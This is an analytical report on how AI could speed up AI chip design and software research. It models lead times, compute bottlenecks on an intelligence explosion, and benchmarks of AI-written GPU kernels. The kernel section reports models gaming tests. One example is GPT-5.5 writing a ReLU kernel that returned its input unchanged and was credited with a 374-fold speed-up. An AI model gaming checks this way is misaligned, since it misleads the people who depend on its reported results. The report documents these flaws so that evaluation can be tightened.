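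These scores are already out of date. The models of late 2026 are much better programmers, and most of the tests gave models only one attempt, while OpenAI's agents can run a simulator, read the result and try again all night. The benchmarks are more useful for showing which tasks were difficult for models. A model that writes RTL well but writes poor tests moves work to verification instead of removing it. If the same model writes both the design and its tests, it may also misread the specification the same way twice, and the tests will then pass a faulty design.

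There is no sign yet that first versions of chips are getting better across the industry. Most participants in Siemens' 2026 survey already used AI in verification, yet first-version success had fallen to 5%. This doesn't prove that AI failed to help, because few companies had used it broadly and chips keep getting more complicated. But if AI agents had already made verification easy, the success rate would probably be higher.

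### Why a tenfold tool gives less than a tenfold speed-up

A tool that does one task ten times as fast may have a modest effect on a project. Let p be the share of design time the tool affects and k how many times faster it makes that share. The whole design then becomes

s = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. If Cadence's tenfold claim were right for 30% of the work, s would be 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4. At half the work it would be 1.8, and at 90% it would be 5.3.

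If AI accounts for all of Jalapeño's speedup of 1.5 to 2 times, a tool that made its tasks ten times faster would have handled between 37% and 56% of the design time (p). The rest would be work that agents didn't speed up, such as settling the architecture, agreeing on interfaces with Broadcom, or waiting for long runs of layout software. As agents take on more of these tasks, p rises, and the remaining tasks determine how fast the design can go. Raising p from 80% to 90% increases the overall speedup (s) more than raising it from zero to 50% does.

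### What faster design does to the total

Now let D be the design time before tape-out, R all the time after it, and s the speed-up of design. The lead time is

T = R + D/s.

If D is 18 months and R is 24 months, for example, it takes 42 months until chips exist in useful numbers. R is much shorter for the first working chip. Six months is a cautious figure, and Jalapeño took that long if its samples arrived in May 2026.

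| Speed-up of design (s) | Design time | First working chip (R = 6) | Useful numbers (R = 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 18 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 15 months | 33 months |
| 10 | 1.8 months | 7.8 months | 25.8 months |
| Instant design | 0 | 6 months | 24 months |

Doubling the speed of design saves nine of the 42 months, or 21%. Making design instant saves 18 months, or 43%, which is the most that better design tools can save. The first doubling gets half of that, and going from ten times as fast to instant saves less than two months.

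Using AI to speed up design shortens the wait for the first working chip by a much larger percentage than the wait until a developer could train a large model on the new chips. Doubling design speed cuts the wait for the first chip by 38%, and instant design cuts it by 75%. The gap between the first chip and large-scale training stays at 18 months, so it makes up a larger share of the total wait as design gets faster.

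Jalapeño's schedule is close to the example. The project took about 16 months from first hiring to tape-out, and large-scale shipments will begin about 25 months after that, for a total of 41. If concept to tape-out had taken the usual 18 to 24 months instead of 12, the total would have been 47 to 53 months. The faster design therefore saved between 13% and 23% of the lead time, including any part of the saving due to Broadcom. If OpenAI had finished the layout on the day it started hiring, and the later steps had taken the same time, large-scale shipments would have begun in about August 2026.

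In the formula, R doesn't depend on design speed, but rushing the design could make R longer. With D = 18 months, a speed-up of 1.5 saves six months, but one extra four-month respin caused by rushing would reduce that saving to two months.

Cheaper design could also increase the number of unusual chips people try, even if each one took just as long to manufacture. The formula leaves out this effect. If agents do most of the design work, a company can afford to design chips for several candidate methods and send only the most promising to the factory. Each chip sent there would still need an expensive set of masks, but a small group of researchers with an unusual method would no longer also need hundreds of engineers for two years.

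### Shortening the time after tape-out

Since R is the larger part, it is worth asking what it consists of. Jalapeño's 25 months divide roughly as follows, using Shan and colleagues' dates:

| Period | Months | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 | Making and packaging the first samples |
| May to August 2026 | 3 | Bring-up and software |
| August 2026 to January 2027 | 5 | Second version, qualification and reliability tests |
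| January to December 2027 | 11 | Raising production |

**Fewer respins** would help most with the third period. Suppose 5% of projects succeed with their first version, as in Siemens' survey, and each of the others needs one four-month respin. The average delay is then 3.8 months, and it would fall to two months if AI raised first-version success to 50%. The real gain could be larger because some projects need several respins. However, a company may still choose to make a second version, as OpenAI did, because it wants a 25% better chip and must wait months for memory and packaging anyway.

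**Software that is ready before the chip** shortens bring-up. OpenAI built a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's speed to within 5% of the real hardware, so programmers and agents could tune kernels without a chip. Shan and colleagues think Jalapeño's software progressed faster than Nvidia's for Rubin, which taped out a month earlier. AI has probably helped most with bring-up, but that took only three of the 25 months, and cutting it to one would save two months. Shan and colleagues consider the software proven and expect the remaining hurdles to be mostly in hardware, namely how many chips OpenAI can get made and how well it can install and run them.

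**Better yield** gives more working chips from the same wafers. In the earlier example, 100,000 accelerators needed about 6,700 wafers when half the dies worked. If three quarters worked, they would need about 4,400. AI could help engineers find the causes of faults faster, and designers can plan for faults in advance. Jalapeño, for instance, has spare capacity so that a chip with a faulty core can still be used. But memory is scarcer than wafers, so production wouldn't speed up as much as processor yield improved.

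A company can also shorten R by committing money sooner. Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025, and the first systems were reaching customers by late August 2026, about ten months later. Nvidia had reserved factory capacity and memory long before, and it has customers who will take a new chip as soon as it works. OpenAI's wait for volume is longer partly because it is a newcomer. The wait may also be partly a choice, since Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" AI chips than it was forecasting. Millward reports that Tan was unsure whether customers would have memory and finished buildings for the chips.

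If AI did everything that seems plausible for Jalapeño's later stages, it would cut the four months for a respin and two months from bring-up, reducing R from 25 months to 19. If design were also instant, the total would fall from 41 months to 19. Most of those 19 months would be spent on the first pass through the factory, reliability tests and raising production, and design software has little influence on any of these.

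## Can automated researchers make fast progress on the chips that already exist?

Even if AI did everything that seems plausible in chip design, a project like OpenAI's Jalapeño would still take about 19 months to deliver chips in large numbers. Until then, automated researchers would have to use the chips that already exist. They could probably speed up software progress to several times today's pace for a while. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends mainly on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. The first study to estimate this from AI companies' data gave two opposite answers.

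### What a software intelligence explosion requires

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI that could do every part of AI research. A company with enough chips to train a leading model can then use those chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If the copies worked as researchers, they would improve the software. The same chips could then run more or better researchers, and the cycle would repeat. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find.

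In a simplified example from Eth and Davidson, each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers instead of one. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if progress fizzles | Months | Papers needed if progress explodes | Months |
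|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Each doubling also doubles the number of researchers, so progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last. If each needs three times as many, progress slows. If each needs 1.5 times as many, it takes three quarters as long as the one before, and an endless series of doublings would fit into eight months, though software would approach some physical limit first.

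To apply this to real software, Eth and Davidson define the returns to research as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its estimates run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

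Eth and Davidson raise the figure to between 1 and 4, because Epoch AI's estimates mostly count efficiency and leave out new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers' computing power for experiments grew every year. They put the chance of an explosion on fixed hardware at 30–60%.

Progress could be fast even without an explosion. If the first doubling took a month and returns were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider that similar to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware combined.

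Training new models takes time too, but this would probably delay an explosion more than prevent it. Suppose the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. Any number of runs would then fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75% as long. Developers would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs rather than to make the model more capable.

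### Why chips might limit the pace

The main objection is that researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, which takes chips. Beyond some point, adding researchers would mostly lengthen the queue of untested ideas. Automated researchers also run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a future in which AI develops its own successors and only compute limits the pace.

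Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = [a K^r + (1 − a) L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. Each is scaled to equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The parameter r sets how well one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − r).

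If r is below 0, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K held at 1, the speed approaches a ceiling of a^(1/r). For a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed. For r = −1, it is only twice today's speed. The next table gives the speed for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed and a = 0.5.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
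|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, progress is about three times as fast whether r is 0 or −0.2. With a million times the labour, it is 1,000 times as fast if r is 0 but only 24 times as fast if r is −0.2. A software intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions, so how far it went could depend on a difference in r that would be hard to detect today. The ceiling is also very sensitive to a. With r = −0.2, it is about 410 if a is 0.3 and about 6 if a is 0.7.

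A ceiling of 32 would still allow about a year's worth of progress every 11 days at first. But improvements get harder to find, so once research reached its maximum speed, each doubling of software would take longer than the last.

Epoch AI has used evidence from other industries to argue that the ceiling on the speed-up is low. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which means r is about −0.4 and the speed-up is limited to about 6 times. Estimates of r for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of about 2 to 100 times.

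### How far to trust the formula

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, argues that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. Economists often fit the formula to data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes only about twofold, so applying the result to a million-fold change goes far beyond anything they have observed. This weakens the case for a low ceiling, but also any claim that there is no ceiling, since r = 0 is just as untested for changes that large.

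Davidson also points out that the economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates over longer periods put r closer to 0, perhaps because companies reorganise their work to use whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI systems might make such changes in days or weeks instead of years.

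Davidson also argues that researchers could run more experiments without more chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Better software would then increase both inputs together, so the ceiling would rise as fast as the software improved. In the formula, doubling both K and L doubles Y whatever the value of r.

A sceptic can answer that researchers mainly need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grow as the software improves, so the number of such experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total stock of AI chips, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is evidence against a hard limit, but it is not conclusive, because the number of researchers also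 grew and may have made up for part of the shortage.

Other routes need fewer large experiments. AI researchers could improve prompts, fine-tuning and the software tools around a model, or stop unpromising experiments earlier. Davidson ranks this argument as the strongest, or close to it, and points out that only one such route has to work. But that route would have to keep working through many doublings, and the easiest improvements may run out first.

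Finally, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, given everything that unlimited researchers could do to use chips better. This argument is the least independent, because it relies on guesses about the quantity in dispute. Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion early on but might later. The note gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase the effective computing power behind AI training 100,000-fold in under a year.

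### One set of data, two conclusions

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They looked at how companies responded as computing became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. If they only work together, the ratio of compute to researchers should have changed little. In the basic version of the model, the elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute.

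This version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6, well above the values that produce a ceiling. As computing got cheaper, companies used so much more of it per employee that wages became a smaller share of their costs.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is roughly research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. Chips got cheaper, but AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies paid the higher price instead of replacing experiments with people. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Elasticity can't be negative in their economic model, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

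We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the near-frontier version, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so there is no way to measure how companies traded experiments off against labour. They acknowledge that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong.

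The basic version's estimate is also uncertain. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line at 1. It corresponds to an r of about −0.12 and, with a = 0.5, a ceiling of about 325. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49, with an error too wide to rule out values below 1.

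The two versions also imply different conditions for an explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity above 1 allows one as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

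### Do good ideas show up in small experiments?

The dispute over near-frontier experiments would matter less if researchers could learn what they need from small ones. Eth and Davidson give the example of OpenAI, which predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A company could run a thousand tests of that size with the compute needed to train one frontier model. But in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, a fixed reduction in the size of experiments does not remove the bottleneck. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to learn from ever smaller fractions of a frontier run.

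*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that small tests are enough. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues undid well-known improvements in small models and measured how much more computation the older versions needed. Together, the tested improvements reduced computation 7.9-fold, well below the 21.7-fold reduction implied by multiplying their separate gains, because the savings overlapped.

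They explain much of the difference by scale. Before the Transformer, the leading language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach one level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a better level that requires larger models. Extending their measurements to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the 22,000 remains unexplained.

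This suggests that much past progress in algorithms came from running them on ever larger computers. On fixed hardware, that source of progress would stop. Developers would keep the gains they already had at today's scale, but historical rates would overstate how fast algorithms could improve through research alone. The measured rate also depends heavily on the baseline. When Gundlach and colleagues compare mixture-of-experts Transformers with LSTMs, they find an improvement of about 63% a year, but compared with ordinary Transformers, the advantage stays constant at twofold.

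The figures are extrapolated a long way, since the largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data, and they left out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. But they report that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference between LSTMs and Transformers is off by a quarter.

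*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tests the same worry more directly. It separates improvements that help at every scale from those that depend on large amounts of compute, and finds that the most valuable ones tend to be compute-dependent. In small-scale tests, these made no difference or made the model slightly worse, so a team that screened ideas only on small models would have rejected them. All the compute-dependent improvements changed the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that relates words to each other. The pattern may not hold for other kinds of improvements.

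The Transformer would probably have passed a small-scale test. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grew with model size, even though their models were thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones. An automated researcher could look for the same pattern by testing each idea at several small sizes. This would be harder than their study because they already knew which idea had won. The researcher would also miss any idea that looks useless at every small size.

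### Forethought's estimate of speed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a probability of about 60% that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. The paper assumes that half of recent progress came from added compute, so three years of progress means six years' worth of software improvement.

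In this scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each one thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that, the returns to research determine whether it accelerates. The central estimate of the returns starts from the same figure for image recognition that Eth and Davidson used:

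| Adjustment | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Greater efficiency also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and better tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger computers to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Fixed hardware therefore reduces the estimate from 4 to 1.7. The final estimate of 1.2 is just above the level needed for acceleration, and it depends on two upward adjustments that involve a lot of judgement. Without the adjustment for fine-tuning and tools, it would be about 0.8, and progress would slow after the first jump. Forethought allows for this uncertainty with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 40% chance that progress does not accelerate.

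The second assumption, which is harder to see in the results, is that the elasticity is exactly 1 (r = 0) once the simulation is running, so compute never becomes a tighter limit as labour grows. The estimate of the first jump is more cautious. If we put 900 times the labour into the production function with a = 0.5, r = 0 gives a speed-up of 30 and r = −1 gives 2, which are close to the ends of Forethought's range. The median of 8 corresponds to an r of about −0.25, where the ceiling is 16, so progress could only double in speed once more unless better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs. This calculation ignores the inefficiency of many researchers working at once. Including it would make the implied r somewhat higher.

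The 60% estimate is therefore more credible for a large initial jump than for a long acceleration. It also applies only after AI has taken over all AI research. Forethought says that by then, earlier AI systems may have made many of the easy improvements, though the simulation gave similar results when automation was gradual.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the work AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised, and none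 of the measured work was fully autonomous.

Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The resulting index relies on the company's own product as judge, and it measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. In the production function, it indicates that L is growing, but it doesn't measure r or how much progress Anthropic would have made without new chips.

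Estimating r requires knowing how much faster labour must become before overall progress doubles. Several organisations have guessed, and their answers differ widely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, guesses in a note that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight. Anthropic said that its staff would need roughly ten times the gain it had observed from its Mythos model, or about 40 times in all. The table converts each guess into a value of r, with a = 0.5.

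| Source of the guess | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Implied r | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 | About 0.3 | None |
| Redwood Research | 5 | −0.35 | 7 |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 | −0.7 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | 40 | −0.96 | 2.1 |

The conversion is rough because the organisations may mean different things by productivity or progress, and a different value of a would change every row. But the guesses cover nearly the whole range from no ceiling to a ceiling of two, so the views of people who work closely with these systems vary as much as the economic estimates do. Redwood Research doubts Anthropic's figure and thinks that labour 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace of progress.

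The companies have better evidence, but little of it is public. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Getting more from each experiment

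*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to the problem of fixed hardware by measuring how much computing an AI system needs to make a given amount of research progress. In each of eight tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, the AI system designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every participant, runs the experiments on a single H100, with up to 40 hours of computing per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt.

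The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically reached the same result with less than half the computing time. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In the production function, choosing experiments 2.3 times as well has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much compute, so it raises both the current speed and the ceiling. With r = −0.2, the ceiling would rise from 32 to about 74. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, after a year the same chips would do the work of 16 times as many, and a shortage of compute would matter much less.

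The efficiency figure mostly reflects how quickly a model reaches a result that an expert also reached. In the same tests, the quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. So the models have recently improved more at reaching known kinds of result quickly than at going beyond them.

The models also did not invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Most used or combined published methods, some modified a published method, and none contained an essential part that was new. The human experts' solutions contained nothing essential that was new either, so the tasks may not reward invention within 40 hours. Either way, the results provide little evidence about whether AI could discover a replacement for today's neural networks.

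In one of the experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn directly tested whether thinking can replace computing by making Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with its chip, but the total cost rose by 53%. The error range, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. Still, estimates of r need measurements like this one, which increase labour while keeping the hardware the same.

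The tests favoured AI because every task had a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models also judged results less carefully than the best experts, who measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Each experiment ran on one chip, so the tests can't show whether the same skill would save computing in experiments that use thousands.

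Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into two existing models of AI progress and called the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's model, their figures raised the chance that better research judgement alone would make progress accelerate from 51% to 88%. This result assumes that skills they did not test, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve as fast as the ones they did.

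The other model is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculated that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening. In their model, effective research effort has to rise by about 15% for every point that AI gains on an index of general ability for progress to sustain itself, and they estimated a rise of about 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn's results add a separate effect, because better choice of experiments raises effective experimental compute by about another 15% per point. With that included, progress would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider likely.

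That result requires a fully automated laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and it would not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. By Anthropic's count, Claude did none of the company's measured research work without people in August 2026.

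## Could automated research quickly bring in a method that needs new hardware?

Automated researchers could probably find out within months whether a method that needs new hardware was worth building a chip for. They would then have to wait for the chips before training a leading model with it. The wait would last until about 2030 on current schedules, or until mid-2028 if AI sped up every step it plausibly could. There are several ways to avoid or shorten the wait, and how well they work depends largely on why the method runs badly on GPUs.

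The method in the earlier example needs a tenth of the present method's operations but runs on GPUs at 5% of the present method's efficiency. It therefore trains half as fast on GPUs, and would match the present method's speed if researchers could double its efficiency there.

### Changing the method or its code

The fastest way to avoid the delay is to rewrite the method to suit installed chips. Suppose researchers turn the example method into matrix multiplications. Its efficiency on GPUs rises to 40% of the present method's, but it now needs a fifth of the present method's operations instead of a tenth. It then trains twice as fast as the present method (5 × 0.4 = 2) without new chips. AI agents are well suited to searching for such rewrites because each small training run gives them a clear score. The approach fails when rewriting removes whatever made the method good.

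If the method can't change, agents can still write better kernels for it. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's system for doing this on several makes of accelerator. The system produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and chip that Meta tried, made production workloads 1.25 to 17 times as fast, and cut development time from weeks to hours.

Many reported gains shrink under stricter tests, partly because models exploit flaws in the tests. *LARK* (2026) cites an earlier study in which some kernels got fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting the test program. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger fake speed-up. The standard test for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, and the benchmark credited it with a 374-fold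 speed-up. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests and let the ordinary software used as the baseline run on the GPU's matrix units. The fairer baseline lowered the scores more than the hidden tests did.

Kernels that don't game their tests can also work poorly in real use. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) put kernels from five agents into 11 complete models. Only 22 of the 110 sets of kernels ran correctly without changes, and the gains were much smaller than in isolated tests.

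| Test | First speed-up | Speed-up under the stricter test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *LARK* | 3.13 times | 1.49 times | Tasks with fake results left out |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.43 times | 0.88 times | Hidden tests and a fairer comparison |
| *FastKernels* | 1.6–6.6 times | At most 1.25 times | Kernels ran inside whole models |

Zhang and colleagues gave each model a single turn per attempt, and agents that can run and revise their code for days do better. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote attention kernels that ran 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, both of which expert teams had spent months tuning. People helped by sending 162 short messages, while the agent took 11,500 actions. An agent with more tools but no human help got stuck at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. *Harness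 Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) also found that agents with expert direction beat fully autonomous ones on every operation tested.

Agents have more room to speed up a new method's code, because nobody has tuned it yet. In *FastKernels*, agents' code for ordinary language models ran within 6% of the existing speed, faster or slower, but they made a model with a less common form of attention up to 1.5 times as fast. Agents can therefore reduce an unusual method's disadvantage where it comes from software, but they can't add circuits to a chip. If the example method can't use an H100's matrix units at all, its efficiency can't exceed about 6%, and perfect code would raise its speed only from 0.5 to 0.6 times that of the present method.

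Researchers can also misjudge a method if its kernels are slow. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) reports that, on operations from real workloads, kernels written by six leading coding agents reached at most about 10% of the speed the hardware allows. If a new method's first kernels were that slow, a test would underestimate its efficiency on GPUs by a factor of about ten. Researchers might then drop the method, or order a chip it didn't need.

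### Simulating a chip that does not exist

Before anyone pays for a chip, researchers want to know whether the method learns well and how fast the chip would run it. They can study the two questions separately, which saves a lot of computing.

Researchers can use GPUs to test whether a digital method learns. To test an analog method, they also have to simulate the hardware's errors. In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) did this for Transformers with 6.8 to 123.6 million parameters, using measurements of real memory cells. The analog versions always had a higher error than ordinary ones, but their error fell at nearly the same rate as the models grew. According to the fitted curves, increasing the number of parameters tenfold cut the error by 41% with analog training and 42% with ordinary training. The team ran each of the main experiments only once. They also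 left out the overhead of converting signals between analog and digital form, so they don't claim that the hardware would be more efficient.

To predict a chip's speed, engineers use simulators that follow its activity one clock cycle at a time. In *Sim-FA*, Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2026) simulated a GPU at 4,000 to 5,800 cycles a second. The real GPU runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, about 315,000 to 460,000 times as fast. *Parallelizing a modern GPU simulator* (2025) cites slowdowns of 44,000 and 480,000 times for older simulators, and reports a 5.8-fold speedup from using 16 processor threads. Simulating the RTL is slower still. In *GSIM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a widely used simulator ran a large open-source processor at about 900 cycles a second, and that their own simulator was about seven times as fast.

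The next table estimates the largest model that one simulated chip could train in 30 days. The real chip would do 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and, by a common rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter. For emulators, the table uses the 50 MHz given earlier and a more cautious 1 MHz, since *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) puts FPGA prototypes and commercial emulators of large chips in the megahertz range.

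| How the chip runs | Slowdown | Chip time covered in 30 days | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chip | None | 30 days | 2.9 billion |
| Emulator at 50 MHz | 40 | 18 hours | 460 million |
| Emulator or FPGAs at 1 MHz | 2,000 | 22 minutes | 66 million |
| Cycle-by-cycle simulation | 400,000 | 6.5 seconds | 4.6 million |
| RTL simulation at 1 kHz | 2 million | 1.3 seconds | 2 million |

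The computation grows with the square of the model's size, so 100 simulators working together could train a model only ten times as large as one simulator could. Leading models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

Training repeats the same few kernels millions of times, so engineers can time each kernel once and add up the results instead of simulating a whole training run. The longest kernel that Zhou and colleagues simulated lasted less than a thousandth of a second on the chip and took under five minutes to simulate. Their predictions for one attention kernel were within 5.7% of the real times on average.

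However, they got that accuracy by adjusting the simulator to match a GPU they could measure. When they left out the step in which the chip removes duplicate memory requests, the average error rose to 511%. Nobody can adjust a simulator to match a chip that doesn't exist, so predictions for an unusual design would be much less certain. The simulator also models only one GPU at a time, not the network that joins thousands of chips for a large training run.

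### FPGAs and small test chips

Using an FPGA avoids the two to four months a chip spends in the factory, but *Manticore* (2023) reports that compiling a design for one takes hours to days and a lot of engineering work. The paper also reports that commercial emulators cost millions of dollars.

FPGAs are also much slower than dedicated chips. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) cites measurements in which signals took three to four times as long to get through an FPGA as through a dedicated chip, and the same circuit took up 5 to 15 times the area. A dedicated chip therefore does 15 to 60 times as much work as an FPGA of the same size. The measurements come from an old 90 nm process, so they are only a rough guide. In the example, a GPU runs the new method 20 times slower than a dedicated chip would, so an FPGA would probably be no faster than the GPU. FPGAs are most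 useful as research machines for methods that GPUs run even more slowly than this one.

*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) may describe such a case. A p-bit is a circuit that flips at random between 0 and 1, with a probability that depends on the p-bits connected to it. The machine is built from FPGAs, and at its largest size it solved optimisation problems with 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU. Its builders note that others have written GPU code four to seven times as fast as theirs for one special kind of problem, so the advantage depends partly on the software. They also say that FPGA results can't show how efficient a dedicated chip would be.

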